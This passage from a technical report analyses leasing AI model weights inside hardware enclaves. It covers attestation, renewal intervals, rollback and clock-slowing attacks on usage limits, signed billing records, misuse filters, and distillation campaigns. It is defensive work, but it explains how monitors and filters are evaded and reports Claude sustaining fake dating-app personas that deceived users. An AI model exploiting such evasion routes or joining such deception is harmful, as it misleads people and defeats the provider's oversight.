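| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion weights | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, swapping models | One H100 | Several | 31 to 41% |

The lowest slowdown figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA advertises "98%" of normal performance, although only two of its fourteen published throughput results were that good. Still, the two companies' results broadly agree, and Asad and Grunseid also report how badly standard software performs. Wang and colleagues measured larger slowdowns, but they used an older GPU and did not trace the cause, so their results don't contradict the lower figures.

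A well-tuned Blackwell machine will probably lose 1 to 8% of its throughput on ordinary work. With a 3% loss, the operator needs about 3% more machines to serve the same customers. With a 35% loss, it would need 54% more, which could easily decide whether the lease is worthwhile. A borrower that runs its own machines pays for the extra ones, even though much of the protection is for the provider. It should therefore ask for measurements on the exact software in the lease, with prompts and answers of the length it expects to use. None of these tests covers a model spread over several machines, where the loss could be higher.

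### An approved program can still leak

Attestation identifies the program in the enclave, but the provider has to find out by other means whether that program is safe. Siddique points out that if an approved application has a function that exports the weights, it still has that function after attestation. A developer might have added one innocently, to make backups for example. The borrower could call it even though every check on the chip, the challenge and the key had passed correctly.

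Debugging tools pose a similar danger. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can monitor an enclave running in debug mode, so the broker must never give such an enclave the key. NVIDIA advises leaving unnecessary packages out of the approved program and disabling interactive access for administrators.

Accidental flaws are harder to rule out. NVIDIA's design explicitly does not protect against vulnerable inference code, and a borrower is well placed to exploit such code because it can send the program any prompt. A borrower that also runs the host machine controls the enclave's network and storage, so it can send malformed replies to the program's requests. A bug in how the program reads those replies could let the borrower run its own code inside the enclave, where the decrypted weights are held.

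Settings or programs may also enter the enclave after the hardware has measured it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in the WhatsApp system, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded configuration files after taking the measurement, so an attacker could change them and compromise the enclave without changing its measurement. Confidential AI had to solve a related problem, because its hardware measures a whole machine at launch but the individual programs start later. Without a fix, two different programs on that machine would have had the same attestation, and either could have obtained the other's key.

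The weights are also usually loaded after launch. Tinfoil (2026), another company that runs models in enclaves, points out that attestation covers the machine's state at launch, so it built a separate mechanism to tie the weights to the server. Providers should measure everything that could affect the program's behaviour, or have the measured program check it before use.

Sources differ on how much of the program each side should be able to read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the source code. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually agree on signed and measured builds without unrestricted access to each other's code, and reserves source review or an outside audit for the most sensitive cases. A provider that wrote the program can already check that it protects the weights, so the borrower has more to gain from an audit.

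Reading the source code doesn't prove that the program in the enclave was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. The provider and the borrower can each build the program and compare its measurement with the one in the manifest. OPAQUE says two independent builds of its WCM software matched across 5,948 files. Trail of Bits could not check WhatsApp's enclave images this way because the images were not reproducible.

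Fixing a bug changes the measurement, so the parties must check and approve the new version before it can receive the key. A careful audit takes time, during which the borrower either goes without the model or keeps running a version with a known flaw. The provider must also remove the old measurement from the accepted list. Until then, the borrower can deliberately start the flawed version, obtain the key, and use the flaw to take the weights.

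## How can use be counted, limited and stopped?

Taking a flawed program off the accepted list prevents new launches, but a copy that is already running still has the key. The provider has the same problem with a borrower that launches an accepted program but later stops paying. To count, limit or stop use, the provider needs a control that keeps working after the key release. The control must run inside the enclave, because a borrower could delete a usage limit from an ordinary program.

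### Permission for every request

Mithril Security built a control of this kind for the 2023 project. Its program, AIGovTool, uses Intel SGX, which puts a single program in an enclave on the CPU. The demonstration served COVID-Net, a small model for analysing medical images that the company had also used in Mithril Security's *Confidential Medical Image Analysis with COVID-Net and BlindAI*. The full cycle has nine steps:

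1. The custodian ships the enclave software to the borrower.
2. The custodian starts its own server and sets a budget, as a number of requests.
3. The enclave starts without a model and sends its attestation to the custodian's server.
4. The server checks the attestation and sends the model over a connection that only the enclave can decrypt.
5. A user sends a query.
6. The enclave checks that some budget remains, runs the model and returns the result.
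7. If the budget has run out, the enclave asks the custodian's server for more.
8. The custodian approves or refuses.
9. The custodian can shut down its server at any time, and every later query fails.

In AIGovTool, the enclave must get permission from the custodian's server before every inference, so unplugging the network cable stops the model. If the enclave instead ran until it received a command to stop, the borrower could block the command by unplugging the cable.

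The Future of Life Institute said AIGovTool was not ready for deployment because it ran on CPUs, which are slow for this work, and still needed countermeasures against certain hardware attacks. Mithril Security has also stopped maintaining BlindAI, the software AIGovTool is built on, and moved to a successor that supports GPUs. A commercial lease would also need a better measure of use than AIGovTool's count of requests, under which a one-line question uses as much of the allowance as a request to summarise a long report.

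Faster hardware would not solve the problems caused by requiring the provider's permission for every answer. If each installation produced 2,000 tokens a second, as four 500-token answers, a provider with 1,000 installations would have to answer 4,000 permission checks a second. The added delay might be only a tenth of a second, which users would hardly notice on an answer that takes several seconds. A worse problem is that every installation would depend on the network and the provider's server. A ten-second network fault would stop the model for ten seconds, and a server crash would stop every borrower at once. The provider would also learn the exact time of every request, which a bank or a ministry may prefer to keep private.

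### Permission that expires

The technical term "lease" comes from computer scientists' solution to a similar problem in the 1980s. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) considers computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A computer could check with the server before every read, which was safe but slow, or use its copy without checking and risk reading an outdated version. The paper proposes a lease, which gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". A computer with a ten-second lease on a file could read its own copy for ten seconds without checking with the server.

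If a computer makes *R* reads a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, the share of reads that require a message to the server is

1 / (1 + *Rt*)

In their measurements *R* was 0.864, so a ten-second lease should cut this traffic to about 10% of what it would be with a check on every read, and they found that it did. Longer leases helped little more, because total server traffic was already within 4.5% of the level with a lease that never expired.

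A model lease can use the same method, replacing the ten seconds with a *renewal interval*. At four requests a second, one hourly renewal replaces 14,400 checks. The provider with 1,000 installations would receive one renewal every 3.6 seconds instead of 4,000 checks a second. Renewals become a burden only when the interval is extremely short. RAMCloud's *Distributed Leases*, a design note for a large data-storage system, considers 100,000 servers that renew every half second. They would send 200,000 renewals a second and use at least a fifth of the coordinating computer's capacity.

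The Weight Custody Manifest, OPAQUE's format for releasing keys, requires the serving program to renew its authorisation within a set interval, as Siddique explains for the Agentic AI Foundation. If the authorisation lapses, the program must stop serving and wipe the key. Pogorelec adds that the provider can withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. A provider that discovers a flaw in the approved program can therefore refuse to renew its authorisation, and every running copy will stop within one interval.

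Wiping the key leaves the decrypted weights in the GPU's memory, so a program that deleted only the key could continue answering until somebody restarted it. The program must also refuse new requests and erase the weights. Siddique warns that a change of status in a Python program does not prove that the memory is empty, and that deployment teams must connect the rule to the serving software and a suitable clock. The provider should test this on the real machine by letting a permission lapse and checking what remains in memory.

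### How long should the interval be?

If the provider revokes permission immediately after a renewal, the enclave can keep running for the whole interval. An installation that produces *r* tokens a second can generate at most *r* × *T* tokens in an interval of *T* seconds. The table shows this maximum for 2,000 tokens a second, and its value at $25 per million tokens, the output price of Claude Opus 4.5 at its release.

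| Renewal interval | Most tokens after revocation | Value | Longest network failure the borrower can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120,000 | $3 | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 7.2 million | $180 | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 172.8 million | $4,320 | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 1.21 billion | $30,240 | 7 days |

The sums are small for a company that leases out a leading model. If the provider mainly worries about an unpaid bill, it can accept an interval of a day or even a week. But if it revokes permission because the borrower is using the model to prepare a cyberattack or train a rival, the price of the tokens is a poor measure of the damage. A provider should choose the interval based on the worst thing the borrower could do with the extra tokens, which may justify an hour for an unfamiliar customer and a week for a hospital.

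The last column shows the borrower's best case, where the network fails just after a renewal. If the enclave waited until the final minute to renew, a failure in that minute would stop the model almost immediately. Gray and Cheriton note that a computer can request an extension before its lease expires, and an enclave running a leased model should do this routinely. If the enclave renews a 24-hour permission every hour, the borrower can always run the model for at least 23 hours without a connection. The earlier renewals barely affect the provider, whose exposure is still 24 hours.

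The provider can also attach a token allowance to each permission, so that the enclave stops when either the time or the allowance runs out. Suppose the borrower normally uses 30 million tokens a day. A 24-hour permission with an allowance of 40 million would let it keep working at its normal rate through a day-long network failure. It would also lower the maximum the borrower could use after revocation from 172.8 million tokens to 40 million. Most installations are not busy all day, so this combination would usually suit both sides better than a short interval.

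Proposals for controlling AI chips use similar allowances. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that unlocks a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) measures the computation in clock cycles, the basic steps of a chip's work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that such licences could arrive on physical media. All three are about governments and chips, but a lease could use the same method at a site with no outside connection. A courier could bring a signed allowance each month, though the provider would have to accept that the borrower could use the rest of that month's allowance after revocation.

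The two sides should also agree on what happens when a permission lapses. A hard stop is safest for the provider but could be dangerous for a hospital. In slides about medical equipment, the certificate company DigiCert recommends regular fresh attestation but wants a safe fallback, "not an abrupt kill while a patient is in the bore" of a scanner. The enclave could finish the answers it has started and accept no new requests, or the borrower's system could switch to a smaller model that needs no permission.

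### A count that survives a restart

The enclave protects its memory only while it is running. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi and Chockler, 2025) explains that once the power goes off, someone can replace the program's saved state with an older version and leave no sign of the change. Encryption does not prevent this, because the older version is also genuine.

Suppose a borrower has 9 million tokens left when the enclave saves its state to disk. The borrower copies the file, uses all 9 million, switches off the machine, puts the old file back and restarts. The enclave loads the file and allows another 9 million tokens. This is a *rollback attack*, and the borrower can repeat it indefinitely. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) notes that an attacker can also use rollback to undo the withdrawal of access, even without being able to read the file. In a related attack, *forking*, the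 borrower starts two enclaves from the same saved state so that each can spend the full allowance.

The standard remedy is a *monotonic counter*, a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter by one and stores the new value in the file. When it restarts, it compares the counter with the stored value. If the counter is at 58 and the file contains 57, the file is old and the enclave does not run.

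These counters are slow, and most wear out. Hartono and colleagues collected the figures below. The trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip found in many computers. eMMC is a common type of flash storage with a protected area. ROTE is a research system that keeps the counter in the memory of several servers.

| Counter | Time per write | Writes before it wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 80 to 250 milliseconds | 1.05 million |
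| TPM | About 25 milliseconds | 300,000 to 1.4 million |
| eMMC | About 20 milliseconds | 4.3 billion |
| ROTE, four servers | 1 to 3 milliseconds | No limit |

Other measurements roughly agree. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) found an average of 60 milliseconds for an SGX counter, and about 12 operations a second with a simulated counter of the same speed. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reached 13 increments a second on SGX. It gives only about 10 a second for the TPM, whereas the table's 25 milliseconds would allow 40.

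SGX and TPM counters would both be fast enough for four requests a second, but they would wear out too quickly. If the enclave wrote to the counter after every request at that rate, an SGX counter would last about three days and a TPM counter one to four days.

The enclave therefore has to write less often. Hartono and colleagues let a program keep working while several changes wait for a single write to the counter, which is faster but lets an attacker roll back the waiting changes. A lease can avoid this weakness by deducting tokens in advance. The enclave deducts a block of, say, one million tokens from the saved allowance, raises the counter once, and then serves those tokens from memory. If the borrower restores an older file, the enclave can detect this because the file won't match the counter. If the machine crashes, the borrower loses the unused part of the block, worth at most 25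 dollars at the price above. At full speed, the enclave would write once every 500 seconds, and even the least durable TPM would last more than four years.

This protection can also lock out an honest borrower. In the system that Hartono and colleagues built, a crash between saving the file and raising the counter leaves the two mismatched, and the program will not start again. A power cut could cause such a crash, so the lease needs a recovery procedure.

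Repairs cause a similar problem, because a hardware counter stays with its machine when the borrower moves the enclave to another. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes transferring the counter's value with the rest of the state and ending the program if the value does not load correctly.

A borrower with many enclaves might not want a hardware counter for each. *Trust Management as a Service* describes PALÆMON, a central service that records the latest state of many programs and protects its own state with a single hardware counter. These programs can keep their counters in ordinary files, which PALÆMON protects against rollback. The file-based counters ran about five orders of magnitude faster than the hardware counters.

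Replicated counters like ROTE's are also fast, but they suit a lease less well than the table suggests. *Trust Management as a Service* describes ROTE's protection as less robust than a hardware counter's. Keshavarzi and Chockler designed a replicated system that needs no hardware counter and can recover even if every copy rolls back, as long as this does not happen too often. But a borrower that controls all the machines can roll them back as often as it likes, so at least some of the copies would need to be with the provider or a neutral company.

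If the installation has a network connection, the provider's server can keep the count. The server issues the enclave a block of tokens, which the enclave holds only in memory and loses when the power goes off. The enclave has to request the key again after a restart anyway, so the provider can issue a new block then and treat the old one as spent. The borrower can't restore an old allowance because none is saved to disk, and a second enclave would need its own block.

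The disadvantage is that the borrower can't restart the model while the network is down. A storm could easily cut both the power and the connection, and then a 24-hour permission would not help. Hardware counters are worth the trouble for borrowers that must be able to restart the model without contacting the provider.

### A clock the borrower can't hold back

Gray and Cheriton assumed that computers have reasonably accurate clocks, and warned that a computer with a slow clock might keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. They could treat this as a rare fault, but a borrower may slow the clock on purpose. If the enclave's clock advances only one hour per day, a one-hour permission lasts a day.

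On the first version of SGX, the operating system passes the time to the enclave and can change it, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025). The borrower controls the operating system, and so could easily slow the clock. Newer versions let the enclave read the processor's time counter directly, but the operating system can still interrupt the enclave and alter the counter before the enclave resumes, according to *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025).

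A TPM can supply signed timestamps, but each takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The research system T3E therefore uses each timestamp several times, up to a limit, and then pauses the program until a new timestamp arrives. A borrower that delays the timestamps only slows down its own service. The limit is hard to set because programs use timestamps at varying rates. An attacker can also misconfigure a TPM so that its clock runs up to 32.5% fast or slow. If the clock ran 32.5% slow, a one-hour permission would last 89 minutes, and the borrower could generate up to 10.7 million tokens after revocation, rather than 7.2 million.

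The enclave could instead ask a time server on the internet. It notes when it sends the question (*T*<sub>1</sub>) and receives the reply (*T*<sub>4</sub>), and the server reports when it received the question (*T*<sub>2</sub>) and replied (*T*<sub>3</sub>). The usual internet time protocol estimates the correction to the enclave's clock as

θ = (*T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> − *T*<sub>4</sub>) / 2

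This assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. The server's signature prevents the borrower from changing the reply, but the borrower can still delay it. A delay of 60 seconds raises *T*<sub>4</sub> by 60 and lowers θ by 30, so the enclave sets its clock 30 seconds behind the correct time.

Researchers have tried to catch such tricks by having several enclaves compare clocks. In an earlier system, Triad, a single compromised machine could distort its own clock and push the clocks of honest machines far ahead. Bettinger and colleagues fixed this in TriHaRd, which contacts a time server about every 64 seconds and allows a drift of 15 microseconds per second. That drift adds up to 1.3 seconds over 24 hours, or about 2,600 tokens in the running example. But TriHaRd tolerates attackers on fewer than half of the machines, and in a lease the borrower may control all of them, so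 it would need to compare clocks with enclaves elsewhere.

Newer hardware offers a better solution. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP put a whole virtual machine in an enclave, and Bettinger and colleagues report that both can protect the time counter even from a malicious host. TDX detects an altered counter and raises an error, while AMD's SecureTSC feature gives each virtual machine a counter that advances steadily. Large models are likely to use enclaves of this kind anyway, because these enclaves work with GPUs. But more software has to run inside them, which makes them harder to audit.

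A protected counter measures only elapsed time, which is enough for a lease. Gray and Cheriton note that if clocks drift by no more than a known amount, the server can state the lease as a duration. The enclave should start counting when it sends its renewal request rather than when the reply arrives, so that a borrower that holds back the reply only uses up its own time. Each request should contain a fresh nonce, so that the borrower can't answer it with an old permission. If the enclave keeps the permission only in memory, a restart erases it, so it doesn't matter how long the machine was off.

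A token allowance adds a second safeguard. Counting tokens requires no clock, so a borrower that stopped the enclave's clock would still run out of tokens.

Some designs have no expiry. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose licensing models to individual computers, each with a key to the weights that only its own security hardware can unlock. They give no measured costs. They list as an advantage of local computing that a failure at the vendor does not affect use. A borrower would welcome this, but a provider that issues such a licence without an expiry date has no way to stop the model being used.

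### Settling the bill

At the end of the month, the provider and the borrower may have different records of how much the model was used, and each could have altered its own. The enclave can settle the matter by signing a record after each request or each batch of requests. Record number *i* might contain

*r*<sub>i</sub> = (*i*, tokens in, tokens out, total so far, Hash(*r*<sub>i−1</sub>))

and the enclave signs it with a private key that neither side can read. The attestation includes the matching public key, so both sides can check that the signature came from the approved program.

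The signature protects the numbers, and the hash links each record to the one before it, so nobody can remove a record from the middle without breaking the chain. The borrower could still withhold the latest records, since a shorter chain is also valid. To prevent this, the provider can require the newest record with every renewal. If the enclave crashes before it reports, the provider counts the current block of tokens as used. The borrower can't hide an entire chain by running the model on another machine, because the provider released the key for every launch.

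Signed, linked usage records let the provider and borrower settle a billing dispute without trusting each other's logs. Suppose the provider bills for 430 million tokens, but the borrower has logged 415 million. The provider produces record 8,600, which has a valid signature and a total of 430 million. The borrower's copy stops at record 8,300, with a total of 415 million. If the provider can also supply the records in between, and the links match, the borrower owes for the difference. If the provider has no signed record with a total above 415 million, it has no evidence for the extra 15 million.

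Standards for such records are at an early stage. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a signed receipt for a single inference. The receipt identifies the model by its hash, includes hashes of the input and output, and carries details of the attestation and the operation. Software inside the enclave signs it in a format that common tools can check. The draft's July version leaves the chaining of receipts and public logs for later, so the parties to a lease would have to add the links themselves. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) also proposes signing each output and linking it to the model's version and training data.

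Vinjam and Narukulla do include the links. Their record contains the time, hashes of the question and answer, the model's identity, the device, the level of quantization and the software version. An outside auditor can check it in five steps:

1. Trace the TPM's certificate to its manufacturer.
2. Check the signature.
3. Compare the machine's measurements with an approved list.
4. Compare the model's hash with the provider's published one.
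5. Hash the disputed answer and compare it with the record.

The record is good evidence of which model gave which answer, but it lacks the token count needed to settle a bill. The design also has the TPM sign every record. If signing takes as long as a TPM timestamp, it could slow a busy service, and signing with a key inside the enclave would probably be faster.

Usage records can also reveal too much. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for logs that record what happened without exposing what the system processed. Hashing the text doesn't guarantee this. A hash can't be converted back into text, but a provider that suspects a bank of asking "Should we buy Company X?" can hash that sentence and look for a match. The records sent to the provider should therefore contain only counts. If the borrower wants hashes as its own evidence, the enclave can add a long random number to each text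 before hashing it and give that number only to the borrower.

A public log would help if one side later presented a different history of use. DigiCert shows a deployment that writes its attestation to Sigstore's public log before it receives the model key. The parties to a lease could publish the hash of the latest usage record in the same log each day. Outsiders would learn nothing about the amount of use, and neither side could later replace the chain for the days already published.

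The signature proves only what the program counted. The provider usually writes that program, which could count a cached prompt twice or charge for an answer that failed halfway. The contract must therefore define a billable token, and the borrower should test the counting code against that definition before accepting the program's measurement.

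## Which terms of a lease can a machine check, and which need human judgement?

The two sides can define a billable token precisely enough for a program to count it. "Surveillance" is harder to define, and even with a perfect definition, software inside the enclave would struggle to detect it, because the same answer may serve a shop's security guard or a secret police force. The table sorts common lease terms by how well such software can detect a breach.

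| How well | Term | What the enclave can measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | Number of requests or tokens | Its own signed count | A badly defined token |
| Exactly | Software version | The program's measurement | A flaw in an approved version |
| Exactly | Approved hardware | The chip's certificate | A signing key extracted from a chip |
| Exactly | Expiry date | A protected clock | A slowed clock on older chips |
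| Exactly | No fine-tuning | The hash of the weights | A different model trained on the answers |
| Roughly | Location | Signal delay to a known server | Where the users are |
| Roughly | Identity of users | Login credentials | Shared or stolen logins |
| Roughly | Classes of content | A filter's score | Misuse that resembles ordinary work |
| Hardly at all | No surveillance | The text of each request | What the borrower does with the answer |
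| Hardly at all | No military use | The text of each request | Who receives the answer |
| Hardly at all | No resale of answers | The volume of answers | Where the answers go |

A machine can check a ban on fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore their hash. The approved program should also contain no training code and refuse to load *adapters*, small extra files that change a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. Sharif's draft standard, which expired in October 2026, would put the weights' hash and a sequence number in the signed record of every answer, so an altered model or a missing record would show up.

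Location is less certain. A server at a known address can send the enclave a nonce and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds puts the machine at a distance of at most

*d* = 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres

The borrower can make the machine seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. A reply after four milliseconds puts the machine within 600 kilometres of the server that timed it. If that server is in Paris, the range includes London, Brussels and Frankfurt, so a lease confined to one country would need several servers and shorter delays. The check locates only the machine, so somebody on another continent could still log in to it.

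Logins are also weak evidence of who is using a model. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes resellers who got around the company's country restrictions with false identities, stolen cards and access keys stolen from legitimate companies. A stranger could therefore use an honest borrower's login.

### Filtering prompts that nobody reads

Providers that run their own models already filter inputs and outputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says separate misuse filters are standard for the most advanced models because training a model to refuse does not stop all misuse. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the leading American companies' efforts against misuse have had "mixed success".

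In a lease, the filter can be part of the measured program:

1. The enclave decrypts the user's prompt and the model writes an answer.
2. The filter scores the exchange for each class of forbidden content.
3. If a score passes the agreed threshold, the enclave blocks the answer or adds one to the count for that class.
4. The enclave sends the provider the signed totals with its next renewal, or an immediate alert for the most serious classes.

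The provider learns that the filter flagged, say, 12 requests about malicious software this week, but does not see their text. All the parts of this design exist, but there seems to be no public account of a lease that combines them.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a related design that runs language models inside enclaves to analyse private data. The paper warns that a model can still leak the data by repeating it in its output, so the design includes extra training to suppress such repetition. A misuse filter can avoid the problem more simply by producing only a number or a category from a fixed list, with no written explanation.

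Even a count can reveal too much if the provider chooses what to count. A filter with a category for "company takeovers" would reveal to the provider when a bank was planning one. The borrower should inspect the categories and test the filter before accepting the program's measurement. But the provider worries that a borrower with its own copy of the filter could keep rewording a forbidden request until it passes. An auditor trusted by both sides could inspect the filter instead, and the measurement would then confirm that the enclave runs the version the auditor saw.

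The usual filter is a second language model that reads the text, which adds computation and delay. A *probe* is a much smaller program that reads the leased model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled excerpts from sessions in which a model works through a task in steps. When the model served 64 users at once, the probe cut throughput by only 0.6%. The probe ran on an extra GPU, which in a lease would need the same protection as the others, because activations can reveal both the prompts and the weights.

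*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested filters on a harder kind of misuse, in which the user splits a forbidden task into steps. The table shows the results of both studies, but rows from different studies are not directly comparable because the tests used different material.

| Test | Filter | Misuse caught | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues | Probe | 93.1% | 5% |
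| Alfano and colleagues | Kimi K3, a language model reading the text | 72.7% | 5% |
| *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* | Llama Guard 4, two versions | 83 and 90% | 10% |
| *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* | Qwen3Guard | 69% | 10% |
| *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* | Gemma 4, a general model, in four set-ups | 78 to 96% | 10% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem when misuse is rare. Suppose an installation handles 10,000 sessions a day, of which ten are harmful. A filter that catches 93% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise about nine correct alarms and 500 false ones. If *h* is the harmful share of sessions, *d* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

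*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

which here is less than 2%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would be 48%.

The number of false alarms would also vary by 20 or so from day to day, so the provider could not detect nine real ones from the total. A count alone can reveal a borrower that misuses the model all day, but not one that misuses it occasionally. For rare and very dangerous requests, the enclave should block the answer, using a threshold strict enough that most honest users are not blocked.

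Somebody has to read the flagged exchange to find out whether an alarm was correct. The borrower's compliance staff or an auditor on the borrower's premises could do this. Either way, the enclave must keep the flagged text for a while, which conflicts with any promise to the borrower of zero data retention.

### Harmless requests with a forbidden purpose

Better filters will not catch every case, because some misuse can't be detected from the text. Anthropic's September report describes a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to play the people users thought they were chatting with. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and users saw roughly three invented people for every real one. The operators' instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it. Claude stayed in character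 in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

A filter inside an enclave would have received the same flirtatious small talk. Anthropic's published evidence also includes web domains, app names and the developers' documents, none of which would normally pass through the filter.

Surveillance work can look just as ordinary. The same report mentions engineers who used a model to build a case management system for a Chinese city's police, including a tool that compares a person's movements against police records. Most requests for such a project would probably be routine database programming. An airline matching passengers with bookings might ask for much the same code.

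A provider that wants to limit what the model is used for therefore needs evidence from outside the enclave. The lease can require the borrower to keep a register of the projects that use the model, and to let an auditor compare the register with the software connected to the enclave. Such audits are slow and intrusive, and a government borrower may refuse them for secret work. If it does, the provider has to decide whether it trusts that government enough to lease it the model.

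### The leak that an enclave leaves open

Distillation is the most important breach that an enclave can't prevent, because the answers are meant to leave it. In *Beyond Attestation*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Das (2026) acknowledges that anyone allowed to collect ordinary answers may use them as training material. The draft's narrower goal is to control the release of richer information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Each such release would need its own authorisation and use up part of an allowance that the borrower can't restore by rolling the machine back to an earlier state.

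The best public evidence of the scale comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In February, the company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt looked harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic identified the laboratories through network addresses, data attached to the requests and clues in their infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same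 activity on their own platforms.

The campaigns grew. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic first attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, made through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 151 million from May to July. Its September report names seven laboratories and gives totals for five:

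| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The other two show why a ban on resale matters. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, according to the report, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. A borrower that never trains a model could still resell answers to someone who does.

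These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Just Security reports that OpenAI has also complained, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' answers.

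It is less clear how much the copying helps, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats as the central question. A laboratory that distils also has its own researchers, data and chips, so one can't tell from the quality of its next model how much came from Claude.

Under a lease, a distiller can't hide its requests by spreading them across thousands of accounts, because every request goes through an enclave that counts it, but the provider can't read the prompts to look for patterns. An installation that produces four 500-token answers a second could generate 16 million answers in 46 days. With the earlier example's allowance of 40 million tokens a day, it would need 200 days.

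### What a provider can do about distillation

A cap on tokens slows distillation but doesn't prevent it, and it works best against a borrower that needs the model for its real business. If that business uses 30 million of the 40 million tokens, the remaining 10 million allow 20,000 extra answers a day. At that rate, collecting 16 million answers would take more than two years, by which time the model would be out of date. But collecting 400,000, Xiaomi's total, would take only 20 days, and Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

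The provider can also release less detail about the model's intermediate reasoning, which is often the most useful material for training a copy. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an Anthropic experiment with models trained on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. Models trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Releasing only summaries therefore made the copies worse, but they could still program well.

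Anthropic now encrypts Claude's reasoning. On several recent models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it again. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some of its models also reject a request if the customer has changed the earlier conversation. Honest developers may therefore have to change programs that shorten or rewrite old messages. In a lease, the full reasoning could stay inside the enclave. The borrower would then pay for tokens it can't read, and a bank that must explain its decisions to a regulator might object.

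A filter can screen for distillation as well as dangerous content. According to 许, Anthropic's filter has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but the article gives no figure for missed attempts, which matter just as much. Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts with repeated attempts, and since 24 September it also charges them for requests that the filter blocks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that its new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. This is encouraging, but the figure covers several measures introduced together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it measured the reasoning tokens distillers extracted. The figure therefore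 leaves out ordinary answers, as well as anything taken by distillers Anthropic hasn't detected.

Some distillers switched to other models. Anthropic saw Zhipu give up on distilling Claude Fable's hacking abilities and turn to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because Zhipu's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. A provider may be content with this outcome, but it does little for public safety.

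*Watermarks* are meant to prove distillation after it has happened. The enclave would slightly favour certain words in a pattern that only the provider can recognise, and a model trained on enough of these answers might reproduce the pattern. Giving each borrower its own pattern would also help trace resold answers. However, a borrower can weaken the watermark by paraphrasing the answers or mixing them with other data. Das notes that watermarks help with attribution only after the information has escaped, and Anthropic's September list of defences does not include them.

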